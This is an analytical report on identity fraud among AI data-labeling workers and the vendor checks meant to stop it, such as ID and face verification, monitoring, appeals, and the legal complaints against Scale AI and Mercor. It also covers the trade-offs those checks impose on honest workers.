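A check on graders' work has to cover everything the lab cares about. GDPval's graders considered style, format and relevance as well as correctness, and two experts agreed on only 71 percent of comparisons. When qualified people disagree that often, a lab can't identify an impostor from a few unusual choices, so it has to trust that the graders have the experience they claim.

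A value judgment may have no correct answer to check it against. PRISM's participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. The importance of a model reflecting their values got an average score of 54, and those scores varied much more. If a lab wants data on what Americans consider offensive, it can't use a Kenyan's opinion, however thoughtful.

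Anyone can look up some local knowledge, such as the legal speed limit in São Paulo, but judging whether advice about getting home at night there is sensible takes familiarity with the city. A former resident might judge this as well as a current one, so a lab should ask for familiarity with the place, not just a local address.

A lab's claim about who took part can be false even if the labels are good. For example, a lab might announce that people in 50 countries helped shape a model when everyone using the accounts from ten of those countries was really in Kenya, so people in those ten countries had no say.

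### From false raters to a model's behavior

These papers provide evidence that raters' backgrounds can affect their ratings and that models learn from ratings, but none traces a deployed model's behavior to misidentified raters.

InstructGPT often hedged when a question had a clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts. If so, a preference shared by a few dozen people became visible in the model. But these labelers were following OpenAI's instructions, so the hedging doesn't show whether their identities were genuine.

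A lab with a list of accounts that a vendor had closed for false identities could test whether those accounts influenced its model. It would train one model on all its ratings and another without the ratings from those accounts. Because any change in the data can alter a model slightly, it would also train several models, each with the same number of ratings removed from randomly chosen accounts. People whose country and profession the lab had verified would then compare the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. If removing the false accounts' ratings changed the answers more than removing random ones did, that would be evidence that the false accounts had influenced the model.

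## Identity checks: how they work, how well, and what they cost workers

An AI lab that pays for the judgment of Canadian chemists has to trust its vendor to confirm that the workers are chemists and live in Canada. Vendors do this with identity checks, many of them when a worker signs up. Sign-up checks can catch a forged document or an invented name, but they are much less useful against account rental, because the account's real owner passes the check and someone else then does the work.

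### Phone numbers, tax details and payments

A platform often starts by texting a code to the worker's phone. Entering the code proves that the worker can read messages sent to that number, but not who owns the phone or where it is.

Verification codes are also cheap to buy. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of prices charged by businesses that keep thousands of SIM cards and sell codes for more than 500 websites and apps. In the year to July 2025, a code cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan. A worker paid $15 an hour could earn enough to buy an American code in about a minute. The researchers attribute Japan's high prices to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID.

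When the researchers used purchased codes to try to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large seller and more than 90 percent with another. Much of the difference came from virtual phone numbers, which many platforms now recognize and block. If buyers also pay for failures, a 26-cent code that works 21 percent of the time costs about $1.24 per success. A vendor that blocks virtual numbers therefore makes false accounts more expensive, but they still cost little compared with what they can earn.

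Tax and payment details are harder to invent. AlgorithmWatch compares labeling platforms' sign-up checks to the "Know Your Customer" rules that banks follow, since platforms also link a person's name to an address, a phone number and a tax number. A payout to a bank account in the same name shows that the account owner can receive the money, but not that the owner did the work. Tax records may discourage some people from renting out an account. An owner who receives $1,000 and passes $400 to a tasker may have to explain to the tax office why only $600 was income.

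Another person can also supply these details, as may have happened on Mechanical Turk in 2018.

### Documents and faces

Outlier also has workers upload an identity document and film their face for Persona, its verification service. In this kind of check, software looks for signs that the document is false, such as the wrong layout or a printed birth date that doesn't match the coded lines at the bottom of a passport. It then compares the photograph on the document with the face in the video.

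A picture of a document is weak evidence that the document exists. In *An AI Fraud Kingpin's Confessions*, Cox (2026) interviews Yuriy Nazarenko, the creator of OnlyFake, a website that sold images of fake IDs for $15 each. The images could show a driver's license lying on a sofa or carpet, as if its owner had just photographed it. According to the US Department of Justice, the site made more than a million dollars, and Nazarenko pleaded guilty. He told Cox that North Koreans working remotely in IT under false identities had used the site. People found the images useful enough to buy, but the case doesn't show how often they would pass a particular vendor's check.

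Comparing faces can't expose a false document that carries the forger's photograph, because the faces will match. The vendor needs evidence from outside the image, such as the issuing government's records or the digitally signed chip in a modern passport. But requiring a chip would exclude workers who don't have a passport or a phone that can read the chip.

Face matching also makes mistakes with genuine documents. The software turns each face into a list of numbers and accepts a match if the two lists are similar enough. A stricter setting stops more impostors, but it also rejects more honest workers whose ID photo is ten years old or whose camera is poor. Error rates can be much higher than average in one country or age group, so a vendor should measure them separately for the groups it hires.

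A vendor may also want to search its records for one person with several accounts, which requires far more accurate software than comparing one selfie with one passport. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. If *e* is that error rate and *n* is the number of faces on file, a new applicant's chance of matching at least one stranger is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ, assuming the errors are independent. With 100,000 faces on file, this is about 10 percent. With 900,000, roughly the number of freelancers on Outlier, it is about 59 percent, so the software could wrongly flag most new applicants as already having an account.

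A liveness check is meant to stop someone from passing an identity check with a photograph or recording. The software may ask the person to turn their head, or look for signs that the image comes from a screen. Convincing synthetic video makes this kind of deception harder to detect. After the 2026 data breach at Mercor, Ben Colman warned that criminals could use the stolen material to make deepfakes of "countless people". Colman has a commercial interest in the problem, since he heads Reality Defender, which sells tools for detecting such video. No independent test of the liveness checks on labeling platforms seems to have been published, so outsiders can't tell how often synthetic video defeats them.

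### Degrees and previous jobs

A vendor can confirm a degree with the university or a past job with the employer. This is much better evidence than a match between a résumé and a LinkedIn profile, which Outlier checks for, because the worker writes both. But it shows only that someone with that name has the degree, so the vendor still needs document and face checks to show that the applicant is that person.

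Exams and AI-run interviews test skill more directly, but a helper or a chatbot may supply the answers. Background checks create another file of personal information. One lawsuit claims that Mercor shared vetting data, such as background checks, with its partners in violation of federal rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), which follows a Wall Street Journal report. Mercor said it complied with the law and strongly disputed the claims in the lawsuits against it.

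### When the owner is willing

A rented account can pass all these checks even if they work perfectly, because a willing owner has a genuine phone, document and face. AlgorithmWatch's reporters posed as one such owner, a Spanish resident.

A vendor's detection rate can therefore be accurate but misleading. Suppose that of 5,000 fraudulent accounts, willing owners have rented out 3,000, and the other 2,000 rely on forged or stolen documents. If the vendor's sign-up check catches 95 percent of the forged and stolen documents, it will stop 1,900 accounts, only 38 percent of the total.

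Outlier says it verifies everyone before they start work, but every rented account on the platform could have passed that check. To detect a rental, a vendor has to collect information about the person doing the work while they are doing it.

### Devices, networks and behavior

Websites can recognize a returning computer by its browser, screen size and other settings. If ten accounts log in from the same laptop, one person may be running them all, or the laptop may belong to a family or an internet café. If a tasker uses a laptop for only one rented account, the vendor has no second account to compare it with, and a residential proxy can hide that the laptop is abroad.

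Behavioral signals, such as typing speed, mouse movements and working hours, are most useful when an account changes hands. If a Canadian chemist works for three months and then rents out her account, the new user may type differently and work at night. But if someone else does all the paid work from the first day, the vendor has only that person's behavior on record, and nothing will seem to change. An honest worker's typing may also change because of an injury or a new keyboard.

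Outlier gave AlgorithmWatch no error rates for the behavioral signals it uses. Independent researchers could run a test in which some account owners hand their accounts to volunteers on a known date while other owners keep working as usual. They could then count how many handovers the vendor noticed and how many of the other owners it wrongly flagged.

### Selfies and screenshots during work

Repeated face checks are the most direct way to detect rental, because they require the account's owner to return. How well they work depends on whether the owner is available. Suppose a vendor asks for a selfie once a week without warning, and the owner of a rented account can respond in time to 80 percent of the requests. The account then has about an 11 percent chance of passing ten checks in a row. But an owner who lives with the tasker might pass every check.

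Honest workers also fail some checks. If each worker has a 1 percent chance of failing each week, because of bad light or a doctor's appointment, about 10 percent will fail at least once in ten weeks. The vendor could allow more time and a second attempt, but this would also give a distant account owner more time to reach a camera. Running the check on the device used for the work would make it harder for a distant owner to pass.

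Screenshots might show that an answer came from a chatbot, but not who was typing. Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026) describes monitoring terms that Outlier published in August 2026. On selected projects, Outlier may take a screenshot about once a minute, and in some cases it may record video of the screen. At that rate, eight hours of work would produce about 480 images. Outlier warns workers that the images may include private messages, notifications and information about other people.

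According to The Straits Times, a Scale AI spokesperson said that workers opt in to this tool and turn it on themselves before they start. A Texas lawsuit accuses Mercor of monitoring contractors' screens with a program called Insightful and of deducting hours before paying them. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) describes the case in its account of an essay by Posada, the researcher who interviewed Venezuelan data workers. If the claim about hours is true, screen monitoring also affects workers' pay, which gives them another reason to want to see the records.

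### Supervised offices

In an office, a supervisor can see who is working, so a stranger would have trouble doing another person's shift every day. Someone who has to sit at a desk in Nairobi also can't use a proxy server to pretend to be elsewhere. And the employer knows who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

Offices don't suit much of today's labeling, because a lab may want a cardiologist for three hours a week or speakers of 50 languages in 50 countries. Labelers who work in offices have also faced surveillance and low pay. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) cites a Time investigation that found Sama employees in Kenya earned less than two dollars an hour for classifying disturbing material used to train ChatGPT. It also cites Fairwork Project research that documented unpaid overtime, short-term contracts and "excessive surveillance" at Sama.

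Vendors combine these checks differently. Some of what outsiders know comes from company policies, and some comes only from workers or from lawsuits.

| Vendor or platform | Checks on identity and work | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | Phone code, ID, face video, behavioral signals, and screen recording on some projects | Outlier's statements and terms, and AlgorithmWatch's partial registration |
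| Mercor | Recorded AI interview, background checks and screen monitoring | Press reports for the interview, lawsuits for the other two |
| Alignerr | Verified ID, and a bank account in the same country for workers paid through Stripe | Alignerr's payment rules |
| Mechanical Turk | Official ID for American workers, and monitoring of networks and devices | Changes that Amazon made in 2019 |
| Sama | Biometric scan at the start of a night shift | An employee's account |

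### How many honest workers a good check blocks

Even an accurate check can block many honest workers, because most workers are honest. Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts, 5 percent of them fraudulent, and its check blocks 95 percent of the fraudulent accounts and 1 percent of the honest ones. It would block 4,750 fraudulent accounts and 950 honest ones, so one in six blocked accounts would belong to an honest worker.

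The proportion changes with the amount of fraud, even though the check is the same.

| Fraudulent accounts among 100,000 | Caught | Missed | Honest workers blocked | Honest share of those blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (20%) | 19,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 4% |
| 5,000 (5%) | 4,750 | 250 | 950 | 17% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 950 | 50 | 990 | 51% |
| 200 (0.2%) | 190 | 10 | 998 | 84% |

As a result, if a vendor reduces fraud from 5 percent to 1 percent and keeps using the same check, half of the people it blocks will be honest. A reviewer used to assuming that almost everyone flagged is guilty would then be wrong about half the time.

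If the same check runs every week and its errors are independent, about 41 percent of honest workers will be wrongly blocked at least once within a year. In practice, the errors would fall more heavily on some people, such as those with an old camera or an unreliable connection, so fewer people would be wrongly blocked, but some of them would be blocked repeatedly.

A second check can help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the vendor sends all 5,700 flagged workers to a trained person, who clears 90 percent of the honest ones and wrongly clears 5 percent of the fraudulent ones. The number of honest workers blocked falls from 950 to 95, but about 238 fraudulent accounts get back in, bringing the total admitted to 488. That is probably acceptable for labeling pedestrians, but it might not be for a lab preparing a confidential medical model.

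None of these rates comes from a labeling vendor. Outsiders would need rates from a vendor, measured separately for forgery and account rental, to judge whether its checks justify the burden on workers.

### Appeals

A wrongly blocked worker needs to know the accusation and reach someone who can reverse the block. Outlier's terms promise little protection. According to Cook's *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*, which draws on Posada's essay for Rest of World, Outlier may hold payments during an investigation and withhold "some or all amounts accrued" if it decides that a worker broke the rules. It may also deactivate an account "immediately without prior notice for any reason". Infobae reports that Posada found the same wording in Remotasks' 2021 terms.

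These terms let Outlier act quickly against a fraudulent worker, but they also let it keep an honest worker's money on its own decision. Scale AI's internal records show that it has banned some people by mistake.

An appeals process helps only those who use it. If 600 of the 950 honest workers in the example appeal and reviewers reinstate 90 percent of them, 540 return and 410 remain blocked. Some fraudsters will appeal too. If 1,000 do and reviewers wrongly believe 10 percent of them, 100 fraudulent accounts return. To avoid helping fraudsters, a vendor may want to tell workers as little as possible about why it flagged them. But an honest worker who doesn't know whether the problem was a blurred passport or a shared internet connection won't know what evidence to provide.

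A video call with a trained reviewer could settle many of these cases. The reviewer could compare the worker's face with the original document, which might expose a tasker using someone else's account. Questions about recent tasks might expose an owner who had rented out the account and knew nothing about the work. Such calls take staff time, so a vendor might reserve them for people who had already earned money on the platform.

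Vendors should also decide pay separately from access. A platform can suspend an account while it investigates and still pay for tasks that passed review. That would make a mistaken suspension less damaging, though some of the money would go to people with false accounts. Few workers will hire a lawyer on their own to recover $30, and some may have signed away the option of suing together. SOMO, the Dutch research center, cites a 2024 report by Intercept Brasil that a crowdwork platform used by Google required workers to waive their right to collective legal action.

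### The complaints against Scale AI

The most detailed legal challenge to a labeling vendor's checks began on 27 October 2026. *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, by the privacy group noyb, announces five complaints against Scale AI, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb worked with the French association Intérêt à Agir, the DiPLab researchers and Reversing.Works, a group that examines how apps collect data. noyb alleges that Scale AI collects far too much information about its workers and makes them submit to intrusive face checks before they can earn anything.

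The complaints rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. According to *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026), each complaint concerns one worker and objects to tracking, face checks and Scale AI's alleged failure to answer requests for personal data.

Much of the alleged tracking has no obvious connection with identity checks. Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français* lists trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn, Facebook, Sprig, which runs surveys, and Datadog, which analyzes data. noyb says that every few seconds the trackers sent out a worker's IP address, unique identifiers and the page the worker was viewing. Outlier doesn't need to send this information to Facebook to detect rented accounts, so if noyb is right, it could remove the advertising trackers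 without weakening its fraud checks. Centrum.cz points out that the transfers don't prove that anyone used the data to target advertisements.

The face checks are a harder case because Scale AI can defend their purpose. noyb argues that they are disproportionate. Workers have to film their faces repeatedly, and Clubic reports that Persona may also collect device information, location, addresses and credit data. According to Centrum.cz, Outlier's privacy policy allows it to keep verification data for up to two years after a worker last uses the service, or longer if the law requires it. To show that this is proportionate, Scale AI would need to explain how much fraud each repeated check prevents and why a less intrusive check wouldn't be enough. Account rental is a reasonable argument for some repeated checks, but not obviously for storing the data for two years.

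Scale AI called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate" and said that workers consent to its practices. It also said that it doesn't sell workers' personal data or use it to train customers' models.

Consent is a weak defense if workers can't refuse, because the GDPR requires it to be freely given. Someone who declines Outlier's face check apparently can't work there. La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* covers the DiPLab and Reversing.Works report behind the complaints, for which researchers spoke to 35 Outlier workers in 12 European countries. The workers earned an average of €1,214 a month from the platform, and many got between 70 and 100 percent of their income from it. A student earning €100 a month could refuse a face scan more easily than someone who pays the rent from Outlier. The sample is too small to show how many Outlier workers are in either position.

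Scale AI may have other legal grounds for preventing fraud, so a regulator could reject its argument about consent and still allow some identity checks. A regulator could also approve the face checks and prohibit the advertising trackers. Rijo explains that no single regulator leads the case because Scale AI has no main office in the European Union, so the four national authorities could reach different conclusions. Regulators had not established any wrongdoing by 3 November 2026, according to Popular AI.

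### The breach at Mercor

Workers also risk having the data that vendors collect about them stolen. On 27 March 2026, an attacker known as TeamPCP compromised two versions of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to AI models, according to Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe's *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026). The attack affected thousands of companies, and Mercor confirmed on 31 March that it was one of them. Another hacking group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have four terabytes of Mercor's data. Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe is a law firm looking for clients, so it has an interest in describing the breach as serious.

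Nobody has confirmed that identity documents were among the stolen files. Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* says that the breach "appears to include" ID documents and workers' face and voice data, but that Mercor had not confirmed whether the leak was authentic or how large it was. The samples Lapsus$ posted reportedly included internal messages and videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. The law firm's list of possibly compromised data includes candidate profiles and personal information, but does not specifically mention ID documents.

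The evidence for the videos is therefore stronger than the evidence for the documents. The videos may be just as hard to replace. Someone can replace a passport, but a recorded interview shows how a person looks, speaks and moves. Bianet reports that applicants go through such an interview before they are hired, so if the recordings leaked, those affected could include applicants whom Mercor rejected and never paid.

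PYMNTS reports that Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits by 23 April. The suits allege that the breach exposed facial biometric data, interview recordings and screenshots of contractors' computers. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that some suits say the breach could also have exposed Social Security numbers. Mercor called the claims speculative and said that it had acted quickly and hired outside investigators. Meta paused its work with Mercor, which may have left some contractors without projects.

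Other workers have gone to court over stolen identity documents. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) describes a proposed class action that Michal Komorski filed on 17 November 2026. Komorski, who had uploaded his driver's license to prove his identity to Uber, alleges that in October an intruder accessed images of drivers' licenses in storage that Fireworks AI, one of Uber's suppliers, was responsible for protecting. Abdullahi's *IDScan Faces Four Lawsuits Over Alleged Data Breach* (2026) reports suits against an ID-checking company, filed after a dark-web service claimed to hold more than 153 million American and Canadian license records. None of these suits involves a labeling platform, but labeling workers send the same kind of document to the same kind of company.

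Each additional vendor that stores a worker's identity documents raises the risk of a leak. If a worker applies to five vendors, each keeps her documents for two years, and each has a 1 percent chance of a breach in any year, she has nearly a 10 percent chance that at least one will leak them. A thief could then use the documents to open an account in her name. Vendors can reduce this risk by keeping the result of a check and deleting the images, but they would then have less evidence to examine if she appealed.

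### Paying the same rate everywhere

Vendors could also reduce the reasons to use a false account, one of which is the difference in pay between countries. Infobae reports that Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for American physicians and up to $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. These jobs require different skills, so the gap doesn't measure unequal pay for equal work, although Cook describes them as the same work.

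Suppose a project pays $15 an hour in Canada and $5 in Kenya. A Kenyan who rents a Canadian's account and keeps 40 percent of the pay earns $6 an hour, a dollar more than on her own account. If the project paid everyone $10, she would earn $10 on her own account and $4 on the rented one. She would no longer gain pay by renting, but she might still do it if no tasks were available in Kenya.

If each country supplies half of 10,000 hours, paying everyone $15 an hour would raise the project's cost from $100,000 at the separate rates to $150,000. Paying everyone $10 an hour would keep the cost at $100,000 but cut Canadians' pay by a third, and some would leave.

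Good evidence shows that wages for remote work vary by country and that taskers look for accounts in rich countries. There seems to be no published trial in which a labeling vendor equalized pay and measured the effect on account fraud. A vendor could run one by offering a single rate on some projects and its usual rates on similar ones, then comparing how many rented accounts it found in each group. Cook reports that at a 2024 meeting held by Partnership on AI and Fairwork, AI companies and the firms they outsource to accepted the need for better pay, but no workers were there when the discussion turned to representation.

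### Letting excluded workers register

Equal pay doesn't help people who can't open an account. A platform could register Kenyan mathematicians under their own names and give them every project that doesn't depend on where they live. It would then know who they were and could hold them to its confidentiality rules. A lab that wanted only Canadians could still exclude them, and could be more confident that the people using Canadian accounts were in Canada.

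The evidence for this is indirect. The cases of the Kenyan taskers who answered AlgorithmWatch's advertisement and of Joseph, the student in Kerala whom Mechanical Turk rejected, suggest that exclusion creates demand for false accounts, but they can't show how many people would stop using such accounts if they could join the platforms legally. Someone who already runs 40 accounts would probably keep them.

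A vendor could offer an amnesty on a trial basis. Taskers who registered under their own names and disclosed the account they had been using would keep their earnings and could apply for suitable work. The vendor would learn how its checks had failed. Taskers would have to trust the vendor not to ban them later, and after the Remotasks closures many might refuse to take part.

### Employing workers directly

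Many vendors treat workers as independent contractors, and some workers are contesting that status. Infobae reports that Scale AI and its co-defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses in California, while denying that they broke the law. The judge had not given final approval as of 17 November 2026. The plaintiffs in the Texas suit against Mercor argue that the company wrongly classified lawyers, doctors and engineers as contractors.

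The benefit of hiring workers as employees comes mostly from regular contact and stable work. An employer that works with the same people every day has more chances to notice if someone else has taken one person's place, and an employee with a steady salary has less need for a second account. But a job contract doesn't verify who is doing the work remotely, and the North Koreans who reportedly used OnlyFake were posing as remote IT workers.

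Employment can also give workers a better way to contest decisions. In March 2023, according to Cook, a Kenyan judge temporarily blocked plans to dismiss 260 people who moderated content for Facebook. These workers got a hearing before they lost their jobs, unlike the Kenyans whose Remotasks accounts closed a year later. Despite the ruling, Meta moved the work from Kenya to West Africa while the case continued.

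### Auditing the delivered data

A lab can check some of the work it buys without collecting images of workers' faces. If 2 percent of the answers in a delivery are worthless, experts who examine 150 answers chosen at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one worthless answer. A larger sample would let the lab estimate the percentage of worthless answers more precisely. The lab could refuse to pay for a bad delivery, which would give the vendor a financial reason to catch careless work from any account, including those of verified workers.

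Audits work well for tasks whose answers an expert can confirm, but are much weaker when the lab is paying for opinions. They also can't show whether the worker agreed to keep the project secret.

Nobody seems to have published an independent audit of a large vendor's deliveries. The best evidence for audits comes from smaller projects in which researchers compared workers' answers with their own or had several experts review each task. Those reviews caught mistakes, but they weren't designed to find rented accounts. A vendor could therefore use audits for most checkable tasks and keep face checks for projects where the rater's country, profession or legal commitment matters. Far fewer workers would then have to film themselves every week.
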